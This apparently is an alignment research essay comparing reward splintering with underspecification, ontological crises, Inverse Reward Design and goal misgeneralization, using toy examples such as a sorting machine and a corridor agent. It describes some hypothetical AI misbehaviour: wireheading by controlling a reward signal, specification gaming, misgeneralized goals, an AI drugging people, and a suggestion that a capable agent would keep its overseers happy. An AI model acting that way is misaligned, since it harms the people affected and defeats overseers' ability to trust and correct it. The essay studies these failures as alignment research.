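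In a related example from Armstrong's 2020 post, a machine that has been sorting objects by outward appearance learns that they contain metal. All the rubes in training contained palladium, but many rubes in the wider world contain vanadium. If the machine compares its new world-model with a model of its training environment, it finds that "rube" has become ambiguous. It has then detected that it is out-of-distribution on a feature that neither it nor its trainers had noticed during training. A detector limited to outward appearance would miss this, because a rube with vanadium looks normal.

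Some ambiguities are too rare to count for much in the usual measures of shift. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves a limit on how much a small covariate shift can harm a model's performance. It measures the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If a model's error was within ε/2 of the best possible before the shift, and the divergence is at most ε²/8, its error will be within ε of the best possible afterwards.

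With ε = 0.1, the theorem allows a divergence of at most 0.00125. If one object in a thousand is now a red furred cube and the rest are as before, the divergence is about 0.001, so the theorem applies and every sorting rule that was nearly the best remains so. But two of those rules may disagree about the red furred cubes, with one putting them all in the rube bin and the other putting them all in the blegg bin. The guarantee covers only average performance, which the cubes are too rare to affect much, so it offers little protection when a single mistake would be serious.

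### Underspecification, the Rashomon effect and predictive multiplicity

A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's 2022 post asked how splintering differs from underspecification, and also named the Rashomon effect and predictive multiplicity. The last three terms all describe problems with many good solutions.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a structural mismatch between training and use. In one example of such a mismatch, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions in some medical photographs. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so the best possible predictor on that data had to rely on them, and any well-trained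 model would fail in the same way on unmarked skin. When a procedure is underspecified, by contrast, identically trained models can fail in different ways.

To test for this, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting parameters. The copies performed almost identically on the standard ImageNet test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the standard test did not reliably predict which copies would be most accurate on the pixelated images.

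On ObjectNet, a set of photos of everyday objects in unusual settings, two copies also gave different answers for 51% of the images on average, compared with about 25% for ordinary images of the same classes. Distribution shift alone could explain the fall in average accuracy, but not the growing spread between copies, since they were all tested on the same images. D'Amour and colleagues also found underspecification in medical imaging, language processing and clinical prediction.

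Their epidemic example shows how the ambiguity arises. Early in an outbreak, case numbers grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. The early data reveal only this difference. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 per day with a D of 5 days. But in the standard model, infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first case and about 15% in the second.

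The *Rashomon effect* concerns the different explanations that can fit the same data. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) traces the term to the statistician Leo Breiman, who pointed out in 2001 that many different models can achieve similar error rates. He named the effect after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. In the factory, a rule based on colour and a rule based on texture sort the training objects identically but explain differently what makes an object a rube.

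Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define predictive multiplicity as the existence of competing models that perform almost equally well but make conflicting predictions for some of the training examples. In a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, they found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave different predictions for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which of the competing models was chosen.

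This is less like splintering than it sounds, because in splintering the candidates agree on old situations and conflict on new ones. Marx and colleagues prove that the share of training examples on which a competing model can disagree with the baseline is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus the allowed loss of accuracy. If our sorting machine makes no errors and we allow no loss, that share is zero. All the perfect sorting rules then agree about every object on the training belt, so there is no predictive multiplicity, but they can still disagree completely about a red furred cube.

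The Rashomon effect followed by a distribution shift is much closer to splintering. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) examined policies that behaved identically in their original environment but relied on different features, and found that their behaviour diverged once the distribution shifted. The red furred cube example has the same structure, though the paper doesn't use the word "splintering".

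### What splintering adds

Underspecification is the closest of the three terms to splintering, but it can apply where splintering does not. In the epidemic example, the early data do not determine the predictions, Q, but a health agency's goal of minimizing infections is equally clear under both forecasts, so no reward has splintered. If a reward has several natural refactorings, the old situations did not determine which one was right, so the reward was underspecified. This kind of reward splintering is a special case of underspecification in which the goal is ambiguous, the candidate refactorings are simple, and a new world-model makes them disagree.

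Singling out this case is useful, but other researchers have done so in their own terms. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a "proxy-distinguishing distribution shift" as one where situations that distinguish the true goal from a proxy are rare in training (with a probability α close to 0) and common in deployment (with a probability β close to 1). This definition excludes the oversized rubes and includes a belt full of red furred cubes. But it takes the true goal and the proxy as given, while Armstrong wants an agent to find the candidate goals itself, which is harder and would be more useful.

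That depends on the agent having a good idea of which candidates are natural, and recent theory suggests that it cannot get this from the training data. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, argue that infinitely many processes fit the data in a single training window to within a fixed tolerance, and that their predictions can differ by any amount outside that window. No criterion based on the training window alone can reliably pick the right process. A network extrapolates correctly only when the right assumption comes from elsewhere, such as its architecture, its pretraining or knowledge of the subject.

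*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) gives an example that complicates Armstrong's appeal to simplicity. Every training photo of a cat or dog happens to have a red pixel in the top-left corner. One hypothesis is to identify the animal. Another is to do so when the pixel is red and swap the two labels otherwise. People would dismiss the second as contrived, but both fit the training data, and a neural network can represent them almost equally easily. Which one a network learns depends on the defaults of its learning algorithm.

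One response is to fix the features in advance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes language models whose designers choose a library of concepts before training and require every model to express its output through those concepts. Separate training runs still produce different parameters but share the same concepts, which makes the models easier to compare. This approach resembles Holtman's advice to keep the reward's features fixed. It has the weakness of the display case in the factory, since a fixed library cannot help with a distinction its designers left out.

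Another response is to retrain a model with different random seeds and treat disagreement between the copies as a sign that an input is ambiguous. D'Amour and colleagues warn that this does not explore all the good solutions. Fifty sorting machines might all learn to go by colour and agree about every red furred cube, even though the engineers' intention remained unclear. Some methods therefore deliberately train solutions that differ from one another. This is close to what Armstrong wants, and researchers can pursue it as work on underspecification.

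The concept of splintering adds most to that of distribution shift where there is no right answer yet. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) aims to bound a model's error on new data by its error on old data plus a measure of the shift. It assumes that every possible input has a distribution of labels, both before and after the shift. That is reasonable if the label is the metal inside an object, because someone can cut the object open and check, but there may be no correct answer to find if the label is "happy".

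In 2020, Armstrong distinguished preferences that people have not expressed in enough detail, where the agent needs more feedback from them, from preferences that are themselves undefined, where feedback is not enough. As an example of the second kind, he asked whether someone with no continuity of experience could be happy. He said the question has no answer, because people will have to choose how to extend the word "happy". A larger training set would not help an agent with that question until they had chosen.

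## Theory: splintering compared with ontological crisis

People can choose how to extend the word "happy" because the things it refers to will still exist, whatever people call them. An ontological crisis can be worse. De Blanc imagines an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, and the agent's new quantum description may not include atoms at all. The agent can then predict the world better than before but can no longer tell which outcomes meet its goal.

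### De Blanc's method

De Blanc calls a world-model an "ontology" and studies a simple kind, the *finite state model*. It has a fixed number of states, which the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from one state to another. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent can replace the states in its model, but its actions and sensors never change.

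Let O₀ be the old ontology, O₁ the new one, and U a utility function that gives each state of O₀ a number. De Blanc looks for a map φ from states of O₁ to states of O₀. The agent can then value a new state by translating it and looking up the old utility, which gives the function U∘φ. The map can be uncertain, so if a new state corresponds to one old state with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, its utility is 0.6 times the first state's utility plus 0.4 times the second's.

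He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two ontologies, not on how anyone labels their states. If they are identical apart from the labels, φ should match them exactly, and if they are nearly identical, it should match them nearly exactly. To measure this he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from O₀ to O₁, which need not be a true inverse, and checks how well each ontology can simulate the other. To predict action x in O₁, the agent could translate its state into O₀, apply x there and translate the result back. That gives φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, which should be close to T₁ˣ. De Blanc chooses the two maps that minimize

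Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns of two matrices. The first and third terms compare predictions about actions, and the other two compare predictions about sensor readings. (The formula printed in the paper has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the sensor terms, but those matrices have the wrong dimensions to be multiplied. The version here follows de Blanc's explanation in words.)

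His worked example is a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search ten times from random starting points and found several local optima. The best one gave this translation:

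| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about 0.5 each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent should therefore still stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

The translation is less exact than this result suggests. Suppose the agent steps left from new cell 4 to new cell 3. In the old ontology this is a step from cell 3 to cell 2, and φ⁻¹ translates old cell 2 back into new cell 2 with probability 0.715 and new cell 3 with probability 0.270. De Blanc's observation that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers it holds at the ends of the corridor, but the middle cell of the new corridor comes back as itself only about 28% of the time. These errors do no harm here because the goal concerns an end of the corridor. If the goal had been to stand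 in old cell 2, the translation would have given the new middle cell a utility of about 0.5, although nobody had decided that it was half as good.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and hopes that others will improve on it. It applies only to finite state models and is too slow for large ones. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, or if the two ontologies are continuous or use different time steps. He also expects programmers to specify a family of possible ontologies and translate the utility function into all of them before switching the agent on. This would not help with an ontology outside that family.

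A critic found a different problem with U∘φ. Suppose the old world is a line with positions 0 to 9, utility equals position, and the agent learns that there are really 100 positions. If φ groups the new positions in tens, utility rises in steps, and the agent has no reason to move from position 10 to position 19. The critic would prefer utility to rise smoothly. One reply was that φ can be uncertain, so it can blend neighbouring steps. That is correct, but de Blanc's formula scores φ only on how well it predicts, and whether utility should be smooth is a question about preferences.

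### Avoiding the crisis with percepts

De Blanc also describes a way to avoid the problem, which is to define the utility function entirely over sequences of *percepts*, the inputs an agent receives through its sensors. The function then still makes sense when the agent changes its theory of what causes those percepts. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent, works this way. It considers every computer program that could be generating its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and acts to maximize the numbers arriving in its reward channel.

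The drawback of defining a goal over percepts is that designers usually care about the world, and a percept is only a proxy for it. An agent whose goal is the reading "right end" could achieve it as well by taping a picture of the right end over its camera as by going there. De Blanc therefore wanted to put the goal in the agent's utility function, rather than in an external signal that the agent might manipulate. Holtman's suggestion of defining rewards over sensor readings has the same drawback.

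### No counterpart, or too many

In the temperature example, the old term has no obvious counterpart in the new ontology, whereas in a splintered reward it has several. De Blanc's corridor example doesn't fit this distinction neatly. "The right end" and "the fourth cell from the left" were the same place in the old corridor but are different places in the new one. De Blanc mentions standing one step from the right end as a possible, if slightly implausible, answer, so his example of an ontological crisis has two candidate goals, as in splintering. His method picks one because the agent has a sensor for the end of the corridor and none for counting cells.

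Armstrong treats ontological crises as a kind of splintering. His slides describe an ontological crisis as what happens "When models of physics splinter", and list Aristotle's physics, with its celestial spheres, among the theories to be covered. But his 2020 definition applies only to refinements, and a refinement requires a map q from situations in the new world-model onto every situation in the old one. Such a map may not exist if the new theory discards the old theory's objects.

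A goal can sometimes carry over even when the new model lacks the object it refers to. An Aristotelian agent might want to keep the sphere that carries Mars turning. Newtonian physics has no such sphere, but each position of the sphere corresponded to a position of Mars in the sky. The map can therefore send "Mars is here" to "the sphere has turned this far", and the agent's goal becomes keeping Mars in motion. This works because q matches whole situations, so individual objects don't need counterparts.

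In other cases, no such map exists from the new world-model to the old one. *Ontological crisis*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild their preferences. Suppose the believer wanted God to be pleased, and thought the same act of charity might either please or displease God. The old world-model had two situations where the new one has only the act of charity. Any map q can send that act to only one of the two, so it misses the other, and the new world-model is not a refinement. Under a literal reading of the 2020 definition, this loss of faith is an ontological crisis without splintering.

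Armstrong could keep "God is pleased" as a feature in the new world-model. *Technical model refinement formalism*, the companion to his 2020 post, allows features to have no value in some situations, as with the height of white light. The map q could then cover both old situations, but the new world-model would give them a probability of zero. No situation that could happen would have an old counterpart, so the old reward would give no guidance on how to act.

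Many believers have more definite views. Suppose this one was certain that God is pleased exactly when people give to charity, pray and fast, and that people do all three or none. Every old situation now has a counterpart, and promoting charity, prayer or fasting would each fit the old goal. If some people then give to charity without praying, the reward splinters. So whether a lost concept leaves no successors or too many depends on what the old world-model connected it to. Many crises should turn into splintering, because few people want something they connect to nothing else.

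De Blanc's φ translates every new state into a mixture of old ones, so the agent always has a utility function, however poor the fit. Armstrong's q can leave new situations without a counterpart, and an agent could discover from those gaps that its goal is unclear. In the corridor example, De Blanc's agent would assign 0.5 to the new middle cell and continue, whereas Armstrong's might ask someone about it.

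Asking could matter most when the translation is nearly right. An early discussion of failed ontological crises judged that an agent that no longer understands the world would be harmless, but that this outcome was unlikely. It rated an agent whose new utility function is the old one plus a lot of noise as the most dangerous, because people would struggle to notice the change. A commenter objected that an agent with a completely scrambled goal might be just as dangerous, since any agent as clever as a person would see the advantage of keeping its overseers happy.

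### Imperfect morphisms

Armstrong later relaxed the requirement for a map onto the whole of the old world-model, prompted by the move from Newtonian mechanics to relativity. He explains that physicists found the two theories roughly agree at low energies, and that relativity is more accurate where they diverge. They did not conclude that both theories were accurate views of one underlying reality.

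He replaces q with a *relation* r, a set of pairs that each match an old world with a new one, where a "world" is a full set of feature values. One new world can now be paired with several old ones, and some worlds may be unpaired. He then considers several conditions on r, in which a "possible" world is one with a probability above zero.

| Condition on r | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| None | Any set of pairs is allowed |
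| Q-relational | Every possible old world has at least one possible new partner |
| Q-functional | Every possible old world has exactly one possible new partner |
| Q-birelational | The relation is Q-relational in both directions |
| Q-preserving | No world is more probable than its partners taken together, in either direction |
| Q-isomorphic | The relation is Q-preserving and pairs possible worlds one to one |

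The believer's loss of faith now fits as a *coarsening*, a change in which several worlds merge into one, since the act of charity is paired with both of the old situations. But the refactoring equation no longer gives an answer, because the reward was 1 in one old situation and 0 in the other. Someone has to choose between the two rewards or average them as de Blanc does.

A theory that rules out something the old theory allowed is harder to include. Newtonian mechanics allows a rocket to travel faster than light and relativity does not, so a world with such a rocket has no counterpart in the new theory. Armstrong calls this change a *restriction*. It fails every condition in the table except the first, as does ordinary learning, because evidence rules out possibilities. He handles restrictions separately, by applying the conditions to the reversed relation.

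He also defines a length, L(r), which measures how far two world-models are from being consistent views of one reality. It is the smallest total change to their probabilities that would make r Q-preserving. For example, suppose the old world-model assigns a probability of 50% to rubes and 50% to bleggs, and the new one assigns 49% to rubes, 50% to bleggs and 1% to red furred cubes. If r pairs the red furred cubes with the old rubes, L(r) is 0, because 49% and 1% add up to the old 50%. If r leaves them unpaired, L(r) is 0.02.

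In *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, Armstrong (2021) proposes using L(r) to measure the severity of an ontological crisis. He lists four elements of a crisis: a completely different way of seeing the world, similar predictions in ordinary situations, very different predictions in unusual ones, and different views of how likely those unusual situations are. L(r) combines the last three and ignores the first. He suggests measuring the first separately, by how hard it is to express the old predictions in terms of the new features.

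This omission matters a great deal for goals. Suppose the believer thought that God was pleased in 30% of all situations and displeased in 20%, with an act of charity in each, and now expects charity in 50% without reference to God. The old probabilities add up to the new one, so if nothing else has changed, L(r) is 0, even though the believer has lost the object of every plan. L(r) measures changes in predictions, which may be unrelated to what the agent wanted.

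*Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, an essay by a category theorist, argues that none of these conditions captures the relationship that matters, and that nobody has yet identified the right one. The essay says it is unclear what a strict list of compatible worlds means when two world-models fundamentally disagree. For the simpler case of consistent models, it suggests replacing the list with a probability distribution over pairs of worlds. This distribution would give the probability of each old world given a new one, which is the same kind of object as de Blanc's φ.

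### Does AIXI notice a crisis?

In 2020 Armstrong used AIXI to argue that researchers should study the step from one imperfect world-model to the next, and not only how well each approximates an ideal. When AIXI moves from classical to quantum physics, it easily shifts its weight from programs that mimic classical observations to programs that mimic quantum ones. But AIXI reweights programs after every observation, and nothing in its algorithm marks this change as unusual. A designer who wanted the agent to become cautious at that point would therefore have no signal to trigger it.

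This is a correct description of AIXI, but AIXI's goal gives it no reason to notice. The goal is to get high numbers in its reward channel, and quantum physics doesn't make those numbers ambiguous. The argument is stronger against an agent that reasons like AIXI but has a goal about atoms. Its designers could add an alarm for large shifts in weight between programs. But the alarm would also sound when the agent learned something surprising but unrelated to its goal, and it could miss a small change that splintered the goal. The agent would have to check whether its goal still had one clear meaning under the programs it now favoured, which is roughly what Armstrong wants.

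He also anticipated the reply that we can always describe such a change in Bayesian terms, as an update over a rich enough set of possibilities. He agrees that this works in retrospect. At the time, though, the agent is missing a feature, and the difficulty is working out what to do about it. It doesn't help to know that an agent that already had the feature could have updated correctly.

The essay *Concept safety* questions how this example is often described, with an agent that thought in classical terms finding out that the world "actually runs on" quantum mechanics. This wording implies that the new theory is more real and simply replaces the old one, an assumption that the essay says comes naturally to someone who has an AIXI-like agent in mind. Engineers, however, still use Newtonian mechanics to design bridges. An agent that kept its old world-model for the purposes it suited could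 go on using the old terms of its goal, and would face a problem only where the two world-models recommended different actions.

### The diamond-maker and carbon-13

Armstrong has also argued that simple examples of ontology change are misleading. He imagines an agent that makes diamonds. In training it encounters only carbon-12, the common form of carbon. It learns that carbon-12 arranged as diamond is good, and that other arrangements of carbon-12 and all other elements are bad. Then it gains access to carbon-13, whose atoms have one more neutron.

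The agent could treat carbon-13 like carbon-12, which is good when arranged as diamond, or like the other elements, which are always bad. Both rules fit everything the agent learned. Armstrong concludes that the problem has no solution, and that any method that gives an answer relies on a hidden extra assumption. He calls this an ontology change, but it is splintering in its simplest form, because "carbon" has gained a second possible meaning while every old term still has a counterpart.

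De Blanc's method would give an answer, but that answer rests on the method's assumption. If carbon-13 responds to every action as carbon-12 does and looks the same to the agent's sensors, φ will match the two, and a carbon-13 diamond will count as a diamond. If the agent also has an instrument that weighs atoms, the sensor readings for the two will differ and the match will be worse. The diamond's value would then depend partly on the agent's instruments, which don't matter to people buying diamond rings.

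According to Armstrong, richer examples are easier than this one because they contain more information about what people want. The agent may be making diamonds for a wedding ring, to earn money for a company or to show off its skill, and each purpose helps determine whether carbon-13 is acceptable. Among its other possible goals, a love of beauty would favour including carbon-13, while an obsession with purity might exclude it. The agent or its designer may also have *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about how preferences should extend to new cases. Using a toy example means removing all this information and treating what remains as the basic problem. Armstrong infers that how to handle an ontology change is a question about our values, and that no formula will answer it.

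This argument is persuasive about remedies, but it doesn't show that toy examples are useless. The carbon-13 case proves in a few lines that training data alone can't settle the matter, and Armstrong uses bleggs and rubes in a similar way. Extra information also won't always help, since two purposes might give opposite answers.

De Blanc hoped that research on how people reinterpret their values would help. Armstrong agrees that people have some skill at this but doubts that they simply preserve their old values. He gives the example of contraception. Before it existed, people's values seemed to combine enjoying sex with having children, and afterwards many people kept the first without the second. Most people now see this as a faithful extension of what people wanted before, but some disagree, and he thinks a survey taken beforehand would have given mixed answers. He suspects that we call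 whichever values survive a change the true ones. If so, we can't test a method of translating goals by comparing its results with how human values changed in the past.

### Immobile AI and Inverse Reward Design

In *Immobile AI makes a move*, Armstrong (2021) proposed an experiment that would separate some of these problems. An agent in a simulated three-dimensional world cannot move or change its view. In training, it earns rewards by using a laser to move black cubes into the lower right corner of its view, where a second agent collects them. The first agent is one link in a chain of agents carrying cubes across the map. It then gains the ability to walk around, and it keeps learning about the world but gets no further information about its reward.

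Two extensions of the reward are obvious. The agent could walk back to its old position, look straight ahead and resume work. Or it could turn its head so that a black cube moves down and to the right in its view, which is a form of wireheading (gaining the reward by controlling the signal). Armstrong set out four research aims:

1. The agent should learn to understand the three-dimensional world, having seen it from only one point. He calls this a traditional ontology change, or in machine-learning terms transfer learning.
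2. It should generate a varied set of candidate rewards, including the conservative and wireheaded ones.
3. Researchers should find out what it needs to select the true reward, such as more information from the programmers, and whether they can guard explicitly against wireheading.
4. They should analyse how the features it uses change from the fixed view to the full world, as groundwork for further study of splintering.

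The post describes a plan and reports no results, but the division is useful because an agent could fully achieve the first aim, with an accurate map of its world, and still not know whether the cubes should move across the map or across its field of view. Adopting a better world-model and deciding what the old goal means in it are different tasks, and reward splintering is a failure at the second.

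Shah replied that the proposal seemed closely related to Inverse Reward Design, the method that Armstrong had compared with his own in 2020. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). In their example, Alice designs a reward function for a robot while thinking only of environments without lava, so the reward doesn't mention lava. The robot later encounters lava and drives into it. A reward that penalized lava would have produced the same behaviour in the environments Alice had considered, so the robot should have treated that reward as one she might have intended.

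The method infers the true reward from the written one by assuming that a designer is likely to choose a written reward to the extent that pursuing it in the training environment produces good results by the true reward. In symbols,

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the true reward that a robot would be expected to earn in training by pursuing the written one, and β reflects how reliably the designer chooses well. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that Alice is indifferent to lava and that she wants to avoid it. With no lava in training, V is the same in both cases, so her written reward is no evidence either way and the probabilities stay at 50% each. A cautious robot would drive around the lava.

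The immobile agent could reason in the same way. Moving cubes across its view and passing them along the chain would have looked identical in training, so both remain likely goals. Going back to its old position serves either goal reasonably well, so a cautious agent would naturally choose that. Shah warned, however, that at least one project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI had tried to scale the method up and found it hard to get working. Adam Gleave, another AI safety researcher, added that the method's advantage here was its explicit probability distribution over possible rewards, and Shah agreed with him that Bayesian methods of learning from demonstrations or comparisons would share this advantage.

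Inverse Reward Design therefore covers much of the second and third aims, but not the first. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only that the agent has a prior over the possible true rewards and can approximately update it, but someone still has to supply the set of possible rewards. If the robot has no concept of lava, or the immobile agent no concept of a chain, the true reward can't be in that set, which is the same missing-feature problem that Armstrong describes.

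### Later work on translating between ontologies

More recent research has studied when a translation between two sets of concepts exists. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes that one does, by considering an AI model capable enough that a linear function of its internal features reproduces the features a person thinks in. Researchers could then learn a reward in the person's terms from the model's features. This would solve the problem for distinctions that the person already makes, but it wouldn't determine what the person would want if the model's features distinguished two things that the person covers with one concept.

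*Natural Latents* (2025) proves conditions under which a translation must exist. It considers two agents who make the same predictions about what they observe but explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. One agent can be sure that its latent is a function of the other's if its own latent is "natural", meaning that it accounts for all the connections between different parts of the data and can be identified from any one part alone. The theorems tolerate small errors, and without further assumptions no weaker conditions would guarantee a translation.

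On the training belt, "rube or blegg" meets both requirements. Once we know the category, colour gives no further information about texture, and either colour or texture is enough to identify the category. A red furred cube breaks the second requirement, because its colour indicates a rube and its texture a blegg. The guarantee still holds approximately if such cubes are rare, but it weakens as they become more common. This explains more precisely than Armstrong does why some concepts survive a change of world-model, and it doesn't depend on an undefined notion of simplicity. However, the theorem requires both agents to make the same predictions. Someone who moves from Aristotle's physics to Newton's changes their predictions as well, so the theorem applies at most to situations in which the two theories agree.

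Even a system that understands the world perfectly may interpret our questions differently than we intend. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies this using an idealized agent that responds optimally to any shift in its environment. In its example, the agent answers questions about the weather and has access to a report of wind measurements. If training rewards answers that match the report, an optimal agent will keep describing the report when the wind gauge fails. If the trainers check its answers against a different weather station, it has a reason to describe the wind itself. The agent's ontology includes both the wind and the measurement throughout, so it never has an ontological crisis. But "How strong is the wind?" can refer to either one, and the agent's interpretation depends on how its trainers checked the answers.

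## Theory: splintering compared with goal misgeneralization

A weather agent that keeps reporting the reading of a jammed wind gauge still has all its skills. If its trainers rewarded answers that matched the gauge, they rewarded the wrong thing. If they rewarded only correct answers about the wind, but the agent learned to report the gauge because it always worked in training, then the agent's goal has misgeneralized. This closely resembles reward splintering, since the gauge matched the wind in training and no longer does.

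### Defining misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for an agent trained to maximize a reward R and then run out-of-distribution. The agent's goal has misgeneralized if it scores poorly on R because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward, R′. They call R the *intended objective* and R′ the *behavioural objective*. The definition concerns behaviour, so the agent need not represent R′ internally.

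To make "acts capably" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the policy did. One explanation is that the policy is an *agent*, which optimizes some reward. The other is that it is a *device*, which responds to each state without optimizing anything. Each explanation averages over many candidates:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

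Here η_agt and η_dev are prior weights on the possible rewards R and devices d. The probability p_dev(τ | d) is how often device d would produce τ. A common choice makes p_agt(τ | R) proportional to exp(R(τ)), so trajectories that earn more of R are more probable. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and, on average over its test trajectories, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ). Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each R′ the policy might be optimizing.

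Langosco and colleagues checked this on a small grid where a policy must reach a goal square. They allowed one candidate reward per accessible square, worth 1 on that square and 0 elsewhere. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better-fitting explanation.

| What the policy does | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that it is an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
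| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Has memorized one route and moves at random elsewhere | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal from any start, wherever the goal is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The policy that goes to the wrong square is as clearly an agent as the one that always succeeds, and only its low reward distinguishes it. The test is hard to use on anything much larger than this grid. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, that the computation quickly becomes intractable, and that multi-agent systems don't fit the scheme naturally.

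Shah and colleagues drop the reinforcement-learning framework, so their definition covers any learned system. They call a system *capable* of a task if it can be made to do the task well with far less tuning than learning the task from scratch would take. A system's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if the system achieves that goal well with no further tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new setting, the system is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal.

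Langosco and colleagues' definition doesn't require the system to be able to achieve the intended goal. Suppose the engineers want the sorting machine to sort by colour but have given it a black-and-white camera, so it sorts expertly by fur. On a belt of red furred cubes it acts like an agent and gets little reward, which meets the definition. Shah and colleagues would count this as a failure of ability, because no amount of tuning would let the machine detect colour.

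*CoinRun* gives a compact version. Let T be the training environments, N the new ones, and π^R a policy that maximizes the expected value of R. A policy π misgeneralizes if there is a reward R′ such that

π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R on T, and

π ≈ π^R′ ≉ π^R on N.

In training, the policy behaves as if it were maximizing R and also as if it were maximizing R′. Afterwards it matches only R′.

Taken literally, this version is too broad, because R′ can be any reward. Suppose a machine sorts perfectly in training and then throws every unfamiliar object at the wall. We can define a reward of 1 for doing exactly what this machine does, and the machine will score very well on it. *CoinRun* rules this out in words, by stating that the agent continues to act capably. Langosco and colleagues can rule it out through the prior, by giving such contrived rewards little or no weight. Both approaches require someone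 to decide which goals are plausible. Armstrong's definition of splintering requires the same kind of decision about which refactorings are natural, so misgeneralization has no advantage here.

### Lost skills and badly written rewards

If a machine jams on a red furred cube, that is a capability failure, which Langosco and colleagues consider less dangerous than goal misgeneralization. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

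The red furred cube splinters the reward whether the machine jams, competently puts the cube in the wrong bin, or sorts it correctly. Describing misgeneralization as splintering therefore loses the distinction between a failure of skill and a failure of goal.

Misgeneralization also differs from a wrongly specified reward, which can lead to what Shah and colleagues call specification gaming. One can tell them apart by scoring the new behaviour with the reward used in training. Suppose the engineers want palladium but reward the machine for collecting red objects. If it fills the bin with red cubes full of vanadium, it scores well, so the fault is in the reward. If they had rewarded it for palladium and it did the same thing, it would score badly, and its goal would have misgeneralized.

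This check assumes that the training reward has a value in the new situation. If the reward came from people's ratings, nobody may have rated anything similar. One proposal is to ask, when an AI system gives a harmful answer, whether its raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the system has misgeneralized. Otherwise, it has gamed its specification. This question will get harder to answer as systems become more complicated.

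A critic of Langosco and colleagues' definition called it "sketchy" to extend a reward function beyond the training distribution at all, but admitted to knowing no better definition. Reward splintering helps explain this complaint. If the training reward has several natural extensions, the same behaviour may score well on one and badly on another, so whether we call it gaming or misgeneralization depends on which extension we use.

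Armstrong has argued that misgeneralization and misspecification are variations of one problem, because in both cases the designer has failed to convey an implicit understanding of the goal. But merging them is a problem because they call for different repairs. An essay on the subject describes two hypothetical AI systems that both make people happy in training. One pursues happiness and later keeps people drugged in cells. The other pursues a mixture of things that happened to produce happy people, and it stops making people happy once it has better ways to get those things. A reply classed the drugging as misspecification, since the system is still doing what it was rewarded for, and the neglect as misgeneralization.

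The designers of the first system need a better account of what they want, while the designers of the second need a way to give a system a goal based on one particular concept. Neither team would learn what to fix from hearing that something tied to happiness has splintered, since that could be said of both cases.

### Why either can occur alone

To check whether a reward splinters, we need the reward and two world-models, but not a trained system. To check for misgeneralization, we need a trained policy, an intended goal and two sets of environments. We don't need to describe the policy's world-model or show that it has one.

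*Reward splintering for AI design* describes a system whose features change and whose reward becomes ambiguous before it acts differently towards anyone. The system first adds a feature for whether a person starts the conversation in a good mood, which improves its predictions without making it unclear what the reward depends on. Smiles then become a second candidate for the rewarded feature.

The sorting machine gives examples of all four combinations. They follow from the definitions and do not come from experiments.

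| | The policy misgeneralizes | The policy follows the intended goal |
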